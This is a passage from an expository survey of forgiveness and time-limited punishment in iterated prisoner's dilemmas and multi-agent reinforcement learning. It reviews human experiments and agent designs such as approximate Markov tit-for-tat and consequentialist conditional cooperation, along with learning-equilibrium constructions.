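Players must be less generous when their counterparts are less patient. At a δ of 0.9, the limit on g falls to about 0.26, and at 2/3 it reaches zero, which is plain tit-for-tat. When g is 1/3, an error leads on average to three rounds in which one side defects, including the error itself, before both cooperate again. This holds whether the error was a slip or a misreading, because players can be generous without knowing who was at fault.

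**Contrite tit-for-tat** keeps track of each player's standing. A player that defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player retaliates only when its counterpart is in bad standing and its own standing is good. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates once, A doesn't retaliate in turn, and both cooperate in the following round. The threat of retaliation is credible because B earns 5 for carrying it out and faces no retaliation in return. But the rule relies on both players agreeing about who is in bad standing. If A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, A's retaliation is justified by its own records but unprovoked according to B's. B then retaliates, and the two continue retaliating against each other as they would under tit-for-tat.

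**Win-stay, lose-shift** changes its move only after a payoff of 1 or 0. If A defects by mistake, B gets 0 and switches to defection, while A gets 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. A misread move leads to the same recovery one round later. The rule's only punishment is one round of mutual defection, which is too little to deter defection with these payoffs, as the k-round condition showed. Neill shows that when players take turns, an error sends two win-stay, lose-shift players into a six-turn cycle that they don't leave. Firm But Fair, which defects only after the other player has exploited it, recovers when players take turns but not when they move together.

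The averages below are for two copies of each rule playing each other over a very long game with simultaneous moves, in which each player's move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Recovers from a slip | Recovers from a misreading | Average with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No | No | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | Yes, after a random delay | Yes, after a random delay | 2.97 |
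| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes, after one retaliation | No | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes, after one mutual defection | Yes, after one mutual defection | 2.95 |

A rule must also perform well against players using other rules. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three remedies for noise using tournaments, simulated ecologies and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster once the other players had adapted. They studied errors in carrying out a choice, which are the errors that contrition can repair.

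Agents trained by trial and error both slip in their own actions and misread the actions of others. Slips come from random exploration, and the agent that explored could in principle know this and accept retaliation. Misreadings occur when an imperfect detector raises a false alarm, or when two agents expect different routes to the same coin. Contrition can't correct a misreading, so generosity or limited punishment seems safer for these agents.

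### How people play with noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas when their moves are sometimes reversed by error. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play for money. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Each game continued after each round with probability 7/8, so its expected length was eight rounds, and participants changed partners after each game. In the main treatments the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one their partner had chosen. Two further treatments, both with the 8-point benefit, used error rates of 1/16 and zero.

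Participants cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit was only 3, where no cooperative equilibrium exists, and in 49 to 61 per cent at the higher benefits, where such equilibria exist. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which is not punishing a first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after punishing. With the highest benefit and no errors, players were lenient 42 per cent of the time. This rose to 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with 1/8. Forgiveness also rose, from 19 per cent without errors to 47 per cent at 1/16 and 32 per cent at 1/8. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error.

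To identify the rules behind this behaviour, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted 20 strategies to the last four games of each session. They then calculated what each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies in its treatment. These are some of the results for the 1/8 error rate.

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
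| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds running | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (retaliates after two defections running) | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |

Ordinary grim trigger did badly in the three treatments where cooperation was worthwhile. But a version that punishes permanently only after three consecutive rounds with a defection by either side beat tit-for-tat in all three. In these treatments, waiting before punishing helped at least as much as forgiving afterwards. The short games probably make this strategy look better than it is. Two players who always mean to cooperate would have three such rounds by accident after about 100 rounds on average, and few of these games came close to that length. In a long relationship,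 accidental defections would eventually trigger permanent punishment and hurt this strategy too.

Errors made lenient strategies somewhat better at deterring defection. One such strategy is a grim trigger that waits for two bad rounds in a row. A player can defect once against it unpunished if there are no errors, but when errors are possible, a deliberate defection leaves the pair one accident away from permanent punishment. At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues found that this rule is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 per cent, but not when there are no errors. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in any treatment with errors. When the benefit was 4 or more, a player facing tit-for-tat did better by cooperating unconditionally, because retaliating started a damaging cycle of retaliation.

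Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even at the highest benefit, where it is an equilibrium. The 20 strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat, so the experiment can't show whether people accept retaliation that they know they provoked by accident. A supplementary analysis with randomised strategies suggested that most of the leniency came from longer memory rather than from the random forgiveness of generous tit-for-tat. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one attempt to replicate the findings, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

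### Forgiveness among gradient learners

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, asked whether purely selfish learners could end up forgiving without the ideas about mistakes and fairness that human participants bring. Each of their 2,500 simulated agents has two numbers: p, or reciprocity, is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, or forgiveness, is the probability of cooperating after it defected. Always-defect has both near 0, tit-for-tat has p near 1 and q near 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p near 1 and an intermediate q. Cooperating costs c = 1/2 and gives the other player b = 1. At every step, each agent calculates which small change in p and q would most increase its average payoff against the whole population, then moves in that direction by an amount that depends on its learning rate.

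The agents started with random values of p and q. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at always-defect. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, with q close to 1/2 and payoffs close to the best possible.

The explanation starts from when cooperation pays. If an agent cooperates a little more often, a counterpart with values $p_2$ and $q_2$ responds by cooperating more often in turn, by a fraction $p_2-q_2$ of the increase. The extra cooperation costs c and brings back $b(p_2-q_2)$, so it pays only if

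$$p_2-q_2>\frac{c}{b}.$$

In a random population the average of p − q is zero, so at first every agent gains by lowering both numbers. Fast learners soon reach always-defect, while slow learners have hardly moved and some still have a high p. The slow learners now face a population that almost never cooperates, so p rarely affects their payoff, but each act of forgiveness lowers it by c. Against a population made up entirely of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners with a high p therefore stop forgiving defection while still reciprocating cooperation, which makes them tit-for-tat players.

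If enough agents are sufficiently reciprocal, cooperating starts to earn more than defecting, and the rest of the population becomes more reciprocal too. Forgiveness then grows until p − q equals c/b, where a counterpart earns the same whether it cooperates or defects. If forgiveness overshoots, a few agents start to exploit it by lowering p, and the others respond by forgiving less. If all agents learn at the same rate, p falls too far during the first decline even in the agents where it was highest, and no sufficiently reciprocal group is left to start the recovery.

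Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates when forgiveness had reached its minimum. Populations that had reached that point with varied rates still went on to generous tit-for-tat after switching to a common rate, provided it was low enough. Those that had reached it with a common rate still ended at always-defect after switching to varied rates. This suggests that variation helps by preserving reciprocity early on. Variation also helped populations recover after random shares of their agents were displaced from generous tit-for-tat. Every agent returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations with varied rates, while none did in the 500 with a common rate.

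Small random noise in the updates also led a population with a common learning rate to something like generous tit-for-tat. At low ratios of b to c, no amount of variation in learning rates produced cooperation, and populations of ten gave mixed results. Two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection, which is the more relevant case for a pair of agents that deal mainly with each other. The strategy space also leaves out grim trigger, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, which all require remembering more than the counterpart's last move, so these learners could not punish for ever.

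## Training agents that punish for a limited time

The k-round punisher in the calculations above knows every payoff and can tell a defection from an innocent move. An agent in a game like Coins starts without this knowledge and has to learn what cooperation looks like, how much the counterpart gained by departing from it, and how long a punishment must last to cancel that gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017, revised 2018) built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat that estimates all of this with trained neural networks.

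### From a defection to a debit

The agent needs a cooperative policy and a selfish one. Lerer and Peysakhovich train each in a separate run of self-play, in which a learning program trains against a copy of itself. In the selfish run, each player receives its own reward, which produces the policies $(\pi_1^D,\pi_2^D)$. In the prosocial run, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces the cooperative policies $(\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C)$. This sum is the welfare function, and the designer must know both players' rewards to compute it. The agent uses the counterpart's policy from the prosocial run as its standard of good behaviour.

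During play the agent follows $\pi_1^C$ and watches the counterpart's moves. When a move differs from the one that $\pi_2^C$ prescribes, the agent estimates what the counterpart gained by it:

$$d=Q_2(s,a_2)-Q_2\big(s,\pi_2^C(s)\big).$$

Here $Q_2(s,a)$ is the total reward the counterpart can expect if it makes move $a$ in state $s$ and both players cooperate from then on. The agent adds $d$ to the counterpart's debit, which is a running total. A counterpart that walks to its own coin by a different but equally short route gains nothing, so its debit does not change.

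The agent can get these values from a network trained to predict them, but such networks are hard to train accurately. It can also simulate the rest of the game many times after the counterpart's actual move and many times after the cooperative one, then compare the average results. These simulations, known as rollouts, take a lot of computation at every step.

Punishment starts when the debit crosses a threshold. (The paper calls the threshold T, but it is unrelated to the payoff T.) The agent then looks for the smallest k that satisfies

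$$V_2\big(s,\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C\big)-V_2\big(s,\pi_1^{D_kC},\pi_2^{D_kC}\big)>\alpha\times\text{debit},$$

where $\pi^{D_kC}$ means playing selfishly for k rounds and cooperatively afterwards. The left-hand side is what k rounds of mutual selfishness would cost the counterpart. The agent plays $\pi_1^D$ for k rounds, clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

In the running example, a defection creates a debit of 2. With δ at 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection reduce the counterpart's return by 3.8, discounted to the start of the punishment. This is enough if the multiplier α is 1. If α is 2, the reduction must exceed 4, so k rises to 3.

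The threshold and the multiplier both allow for errors in the estimates. Without a threshold, small errors could add up over a long game until the agent punished an innocent counterpart. A multiplier above 1 keeps the punishment long enough even when the agent has underestimated the gain. However, a counterpart can keep gains that stay below the threshold, and a larger multiplier makes each false alarm last longer.

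This design is meant for selfish counterparts, not malicious ones. The debit measures the counterpart's gain and ignores the agent's loss, so a counterpart that hurts the agent without profiting builds up no debit, however much harm it does.

### When cooperation is the best reply

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain assumptions, a counterpart facing such an agent can do no better than cooperate. They assume that the counterpart's best reply during the punishment is to play selfishly as well, since otherwise it might find some way to profit from being punished. Some k must also be long enough to outweigh any gain from deviating, so the counterpart has to be patient and mutual selfishness has to be clearly worse than mutual cooperation. And the agent must know the true values. Given all this, a deviating counterpart gains d and then loses more than d, whatever it does while the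 punishment lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the argument reduces to the k-round condition without false alarms. (The printed theorem has the inequality for k the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after k rounds of punishment, even if the counterpart has defected in every one of them, whereas tit-for-tat resumes cooperation only after the offender does. The fixed limit keeps a punishment from continuing because the counterpart failed to recognise it or had not learned to respond by cooperating, but it also lets a persistent defector exploit the agent again each time it resumes cooperation.

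The theorem covers a counterpart that chooses its best reply, not two copies of the agent that misjudge each other. If each copy judges every move against the cooperative policy, the second copy will treat the first's punishment as a series of defections. The second may then build up a debit against the first and punish it in turn, the same problem two tit-for-tat players have after a slip. A threshold can prevent this, but only if it exceeds what the punisher gains by punishing.

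### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong. In this version, a player that scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2, so their combined result is best when nobody scores. Selfish training produced agents that tried to win every point, while prosocial training produced agents that hit the ball gently back and forth.

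The three measures are Safety and IncentC, described earlier, and SelfMatch, which is an agent's payoff against a copy of itself. In Coins, the forgiving agent had a SelfMatch of 63, while the grim-trigger baseline, Grim, had 2. A counterpart playing the forgiving agent earned 33 more by cooperating than by defecting. When playing Grim, it earned 59 less by cooperating than by defecting.

The Pong results below are from a tournament that Peysakhovich and Lerer ran later with the same 18 pairs of trained agents.

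| Agent in Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

A counterpart earned 12.3 more by defecting against the unconditional cooperator than by cooperating with it. Against the forgiving agent, defecting earned 2.6 less than cooperating, so the agent deterred defection, though only by a small margin. Its Safety score of −5.2 means that it did worse against a constant defector than a selfish agent would have, but its shortfall was much smaller than the unconditional cooperator's. Two forgiving agents playing each other fell 1.6 points short of perfect cooperation, so they must have punished each other at least occasionally.

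In another Coins experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich held one agent fixed as a teacher and trained a selfish learner against it. A selfish learner has an incentive to take all the coins if its partner always cooperates or always defects, but against the forgiving teacher it learned to cooperate. This is better evidence of deterrence than IncentC, because the learner could look for a strategy more profitable than constant cooperation or constant defection. The same kind of retraining failed in Pong. A learner may not find cooperation even when it is the best reply, and the connection between an attack and a later punishment may be hard to learn in Pong because many moves separate a hit from its consequences.

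### Why the gap with Grim does not isolate forgiveness

The score of 63 against 2 is weaker evidence for forgiving than it looks, because Grim not only punished for ever but also compared individual moves instead of keeping a debit. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute the gap to the value-based detection.

An experimenter would need two more agents to separate the two effects, one that compared moves but punished briefly and one that kept a debit but punished permanently. The earlier formulas give an estimate of what these agents might score. Suppose, using invented rates, that comparing moves raises a false alarm in one round in five and keeping a debit in one round in a thousand. With δ at 0.99 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average scores per round are as follows.

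| | Two rounds of punishment | Permanent punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Compares moves (ε = 0.2) | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| Keeps a debit (ε = 0.001) | 3.00 | 2.82 |

The experiment compared only the bottom left and top right cells, which here differ by 1.90. Giving the grim agent the better detector would close 1.72 of that gap without any forgiveness. Giving it the shorter punishment instead would close 1.33. Either change alone would close most of the gap, so we can infer very little from the total about how much of it is due to forgiveness.

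Grim's IncentC was −59, meaning that defecting against it earned far more than cooperating, even though grim trigger is supposed to deter defection more strongly than any other rule. Grim probably mistook cooperators for defectors early on, and from then on a cooperative counterpart was giving up coins to an agent that took everything. IncentC is calculated for a counterpart that goes on cooperating regardless, so much of the 59-point gap comes from cooperating after Grim had stopped. A counterpart that switched to defection after the false alarm would have lost less.

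The Coins result does support a narrower conclusion. A designer whose detector compares individual moves should not combine it with permanent punishment.

### Judging by rewards when moves are hidden

To calculate a debit, the agent has to see what the counterpart did. In Fishery, where the players live on opposite sides of a lake, it cannot. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore designed an agent that goes only by its own rewards, an approach they named consequentialist conditional cooperation. The agent plays $\pi_1^C$ while its average reward so far is above

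$$(1-\alpha)\rho_{CC}+\alpha\rho_{CD},$$

and plays $\pi_1^D$ otherwise. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is its long-run average reward under mutual cooperation, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α is now the slack parameter, between 0 and 1.

Their theorem gives two long-run guarantees. If the counterpart always cooperates, both players' averages approach those of mutual cooperation. If the counterpart permanently pushes the agent's average below the threshold, the counterpart gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The main assumption is that the game is ergodic in its rewards, meaning that the long-run averages for any given pair of policies are the same from every starting state. A lake where early overfishing permanently wiped out the stock would violate this assumption. The theorem also requires cooperative policies to be interchangeable, so that two players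 who learned different ways of cooperating still cooperate fully when paired.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and α at 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. Once the agent's average payoff drops below that, mutual defection cannot bring it back up to the threshold, because it yields only 1 per round. The average recovers only if the counterpart cooperates while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 and the counterpart 0. If the agent's total is 27 points short, this takes 12 rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe this as "giving flowers to apologize". Like tit-for-tat and unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent returns to cooperation only after the offender has accepted these losses.

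That works well against a counterpart that always cooperates, because each wrongful punishment quickly pushes the agent's average back up. But two copies of the agent can get stuck. Suppose one defects by mistake in the first round. It then has an average of 5 and cooperates in round 2, while the other has an average of 0 and defects. Both averages are now 2.5, so both players defect, receive 1 per round and never get their averages back to 2.7. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed the rule to forgive, but in this case it produces the same outcome as grim trigger.

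If the mistake comes after ten rounds of cooperation, the agent does not react, because each round of cooperation has added 0.3 points of slack. The slack never expires, so after 1,000 cooperative rounds a counterpart could defect more than 100 times in a row before the agent reacted. It could also defect in just under one round in ten indefinitely, earning nearly 3.2 per round while the agent stayed above its threshold. The theorem allows this because its second guarantee applies only when the agent's average falls below the threshold.

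For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer replace the fixed threshold with one that changes every round. While playing the real game, the agent simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. It uses a low percentile of the simulated totals instead of the average cooperative total, so that ordinary bad luck does not count as defection. In the Fishery example, they used the tenth percentile and an α of 0.05. Simulated cooperators paired with each other stayed mostly above the resulting threshold, while those facing defectors soon fell below it. In 1,000-step games among policies from 50 training runs, the agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

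An appendix deals with games in which cooperation takes several steps. If cooperating means walking to one side of a room and defecting means walking to the other, an agent that keeps switching between the two may end up in the middle with no reward. The remedy is two thresholds, a lower one for starting to punish and a higher one for stopping, so that the agent follows each policy for longer.

### How luck misleads an agent that looks only at rewards

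An agent that sees its counterpart's moves can also use the reward rule, which takes much less computation than a debit. In ordinary Pong, the reward rule did at least as well as the debit. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the game so that a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is still 2, but in a game of 1,000 steps a defector may do little visible harm for a long time.

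| Agent | Version of Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rule | Ordinary | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Debit rule | Ordinary | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Reward rule | Risky | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Debit rule | Risky | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the risky version, the reward rule no longer deterred defection, and defecting against it earned a counterpart 5.7 more than cooperating. The debit rule deterred defection about as well as before, because it responds to the expected effect of a move, before any damage occurs. But it also damaged cooperation more, and its SelfMatch was much worse. Two agents with the debit rule lost 3.6 points each, while two with the reward rule lost almost nothing.

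Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about outcomes and intentions. They compare their two designs with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between a die that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an uneven split. An agent that judges by outcomes would blame the divider for an unlucky roll of the first die, while an agent that judges by intentions would consider only which die the divider chose. The human participants relied heavily on the outcome.

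### Punishing without knowing the other player's rewards

Both designs require access to the counterpart's rewards during training, and the designer has to train policies for both players before the game starts. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) removed both requirements for two-player games in which each player sees the full state and the other's actions.

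Their agent learns a value function $Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$ from its own rewards. It also trains a model of the counterpart that predicts how it would respond to each move the agent might make. To estimate how the counterpart would fare, the agent swaps the two roles in its own value function, as if it were making the counterpart's predicted move and the counterpart were making the agent's. With $\hat a_2$ for the predicted response, the cooperative and the defecting values are

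$$Q_1^C=Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)+\alpha^C Q_1(s,\hat a_2,a_1),\qquad Q_1^D=Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)-\alpha^D Q_1(s,\hat a_2,a_1).$$

A single round of their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, shows the effect. Suppose both weights are 1 and the agent expects the counterpart to cooperate regardless of the agent's own move. Under the cooperative values, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Under the defecting values, cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting is worth 4 − 0 = 4. The method relies on both players having the same moves and the same kind of incentives. Their payoffs need not be equal. Morri and colleagues also got full cooperation between copies of the agent in games with asymmetric payoffs.

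An agent that uses only the cooperative values cooperates even when it expects the counterpart to defect, because cooperating is then worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. When Morri and colleagues paired such an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO learned to exploit it, earning 3.7 per round while the agent earned 0.7.

The full agent therefore has a switching rule, which keeps a running sum of evidence:

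$$G_t=\max\{0,\;G_{t-1}+d_t\}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the difference between the value the agent would expect if the counterpart had followed the agent's own cooperative policy and the value after the counterpart's actual move. When G exceeds a threshold, the agent follows its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, K, resets G to zero, and then cooperates again. Statisticians have used sums of this kind since the 1950s to detect changes in a process.

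Because G cannot fall below zero, a counterpart can't build up credit through good behaviour and use it for a long run of defections, as it can with the reward rule. The agent also reacts to the counterpart's move itself, so an unlucky outcome does not count as evidence against the counterpart. But unlike the debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, d measures only the agent's own loss, because the swapped term is the same in both values and cancels out. Without knowing the counterpart's gain, the agent cannot calculate how long a punishment has to be, so the designer has to choose K.

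The punishment is also harsher than that of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which only goes back to pursuing its own payoff. Here, the defecting values reward the agent for lowering the counterpart's estimated payoff. The design is therefore close to the severe but brief punishment described earlier, though the agent still gives weight to its own payoff.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent against a PPO counterpart that was still learning. In one version, they trained the switching agent's policies in advance by self-play. In the other, the switching agent learned them during the game. The table gives the two players' combined reward.

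| Game | Two PPO learners | Pre-trained agent and PPO | Learning agent and PPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the stag hunt, cooperation is itself an equilibrium, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets a low payoff. In the traveller's dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 10 and receive the lower of the two. The player who named the lower number also gets a bonus of 2, and the other gets a penalty of 2. By the end of training, the agent was in its cooperative mode nearly all the time in all three games, so it no longer needed to punish often.

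The switching agent did less well in CleanUp-Lite. Two players share a small grid with an orchard and a river. Apples earn 1 point each but grow more slowly as dirt builds up in the river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. A player can also zap the other, which stops it from acting for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined reward of 14, compared with 18 for PPO paired with the agent that always cooperates and 16 for PPO paired with the switching agent. The spread across the five runs was as large as these differences, so the ranking is uncertain.

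The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 by the agent that always cooperates. PPO cleaned more dirt with the switching agent than with the cooperative agent, but it collected fewer apples. A zapped player cannot clean, so this punishment reduces the shared harvest as well as the offender's reward. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less when the main problem is coordination rather than exploitation.

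These experiments show that an agent can learn to punish effectively for a limited time without seeing the other player's rewards. None of them varied K or included permanent punishment (grim trigger), so they leave the question from Coins open.

### Fines that become less likely when they fail

The agents described so far punish by withdrawing cooperation. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026), punishment is a fine. An agent gives up some of its own reward to reduce another agent's, then carries on with the game. There is no punishment phase to end, and forgiving means not imposing the fine.

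Each agent first trains a detector, a network that learns which of another agent's possible moves would hurt it most. The training objective also rewards the network for spreading its probability over several moves. A move counts as a defection if the network gives it more probability than an even spread would, and the fine rises with that probability. In a test with graded contributions to a common pool, the fine was at its full rate for contributing nothing, 0.79 of that rate for a tenth of the full contribution, 0.70 for a fifth, and zero for the full contribution.

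The chance that a defection brings a fine starts at 1. The agent divides the game into periods of equal length and checks after each one whether the other agent's defections have become rarer. The probability of a fine is then

$$p=1-\text{the share of past periods in which punishment did not work}.$$

A low rate of defection counts as success even if it has stopped falling. Unlike generous tit-for-tat, this rule makes the agent give up on counterparts that do not respond.

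Tang and colleagues derive how large a fine must be to deter players from withholding contributions in a five-player public goods game. Each player can put 1 unit into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so keeping the unit gains 0.4, and fines from the four other players outweigh this gain if each is above 0.1. In simulations, the players cooperated fully when the fine was at least 0.3, even if fining cost the punisher as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, which is still above the threshold, they cooperated fully only if the cost was no more than 0.4.

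Tang and colleagues then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not tell this from their comparison with Grim. The numbers are the group's total reward, before fines and their costs, when all agents use the same method.

| Game | Full method | Fines every detected defection | Untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.628 | 24.617 | 0.010 |
| Snowdrift | 119.618 | 119.458 | 31.804 |
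| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 18.959 | 0.014 |
| Foraging | 439.283 | 438.760 | 60.645 |

The varying probability made almost no difference in any of the four games, because agents that met others of their own kind soon learned to avoid fines, which left little to forgive. Without a trained detector, cooperation in Coins and the stag hunt collapsed completely. The untrained detector was a randomly initialised network, which is an extreme case of bad detection, and the test doesn't cover permanent punishment, since each fine applies to a single move. Still, the result is consistent with Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation that Grim did so badly because a punisher first has to recognise defection.

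The varying probability did matter against counterparts that Tang and colleagues had programmed to defect in every round. An agent that always fined kept paying for punishments that changed nothing, while the full method fined less and less often. By the twelfth period, an agent following the formula fines only about one in ten defections by a counterpart that defects at a constant rate. This saves money if the counterpart cannot change. But a counterpart that could change, and that understood the rule, might benefit from accepting the early fines and continuing to defect until they became rare. Tang and colleagues tested learning counterparts, which moved towards cooperation, but trained none specifically to outlast the punisher.

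## Punishing counterparts that keep learning

Most of the agents described so far judge a counterpart against a fixed standard, the cooperative policy that a designer trained in advance. This doesn't work when both agents begin to learn the game only after deployment. In Coins, a cooperative learner starts out taking coins of both colours roughly at random, so a punisher that expected fully trained behaviour would punish it for not yet having learned to cooperate. A selfish learner behaves much the same at that stage. The two differ in the reward they are learning to increase, which an observer can detect only from how their behaviour changes. Defection between agents that keep learning therefore means using a different learning algorithm from the cooperative one.

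### Learning games and learning equilibrium

A learning algorithm is a rule that turns everything an agent has observed so far into the policy it uses next. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, chooses the algorithm before play begins. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft of June 2020, call the agents' interaction the base game and the principals' choice of algorithms the learning game. If the principals deploy the algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, each player's payoff is its average reward over an endless game:

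$$V_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}R_i^t\right].$$

Here $R_i^t$ is player i's reward at step t, and the lower limit handles averages that don't converge. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither principal could raise its payoff by deploying a different one. Algorithms that reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game don't necessarily form a learning equilibrium, because one principal might have done better with an algorithm that steered the other learner to a different outcome.

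The concept comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004). Their version is more demanding. The players don't know at the start which game they are in, so the algorithms must be in equilibrium in every game of a given class. A player who deviates must also stop gaining from it after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

They construct such a pair of algorithms as follows. Two players with k moves each first play all k² combinations, which takes four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the game they have discovered and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other tries to hold it to the lowest possible payoff for the rest of the game. The punisher may have to start before it has seen the whole payoff table, so it assumes that every untried combination gives the deviator nothing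 and plays the best punishment on that assumption. The deviator can do better than expected only by revealing a new entry in the table, which can happen at most k² times.

This minimax punishment never ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players compute mutual defection as their equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also give a version that maximises the sum of payoffs, with side payments in games where one player would otherwise do better alone.

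Both versions require each player to see the other's payoffs as well as its moves. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that seeing the other's payoffs matters, using two games in which player 1, who chooses the row, has the same payoffs in both.

| | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

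The only equilibrium is bottom right in game A and top left in game B. If player 2 behaves in game B as it would in game A, player 1 can't tell which game it is in and ends up at bottom right. Player 2 then gets 10 instead of 9, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6. Player 1 can't punish this without also punishing an honest player 2 in game A, so no efficient learning equilibrium exists for a class that contains both games.

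The average over an endless game doesn't reflect what happens in any finite stretch of it, including all the losses an agent suffers while learning. Other learning games count those losses. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The algorithms reach competitive prices at any speed, so the firms care only about their discounted profits along the way. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let players choose a pretrained policy and a rule for updating it during a limited number of rounds. In their toy prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium pairs a tit-for-tat player that never updates with a win-stay, lose-shift player that does update, and the two cooperate.

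Luo and colleagues also studied pricing games, where cooperation between sellers is collusion against their customers. When the sellers had equal costs, every family of algorithms they tested had at least one collusive equilibrium. The best outcome for the principals can thus be bad for everyone else, and a welfare function that counts only the principals omits this harm.

### Punishing for one block

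Clifton and Riché wanted a learning equilibrium that maximises a welfare function and punishes no more than deterrence requires. They note that grim trigger would also produce an equilibrium, but they "deliberately use limited-time punishments to make our construction more forgiving". Their algorithm divides the game into blocks, and block $b$ has $M_b$ steps of learning followed by $N_b$ steps of using what the agent has learned.

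- If the counterpart followed the cooperative algorithm at every step of the previous block, the agent spends $M_b$ steps improving its estimate of the policies that maximise welfare, then plays its own part of them for $N_b$ steps.
- If the counterpart deviated at any step, the agent spends $M_b$ steps learning a punishment policy and plays that for $N_b$ steps. In the next block it cooperates again, whatever the counterpart did while the punishment lasted.

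Learning must take up a shrinking share of the game, or it would lower the long-run average payoff. For example, block b could have b steps of learning and b² steps of using what was learned. Learning would then take up 12.5 per cent of the first ten blocks and 1.5 per cent of the first hundred. But a punishment also lasts for a whole block, so although the rule is much more forgiving than grim trigger, one deviation in block 99 would still bring 10,100 steps of punishment.

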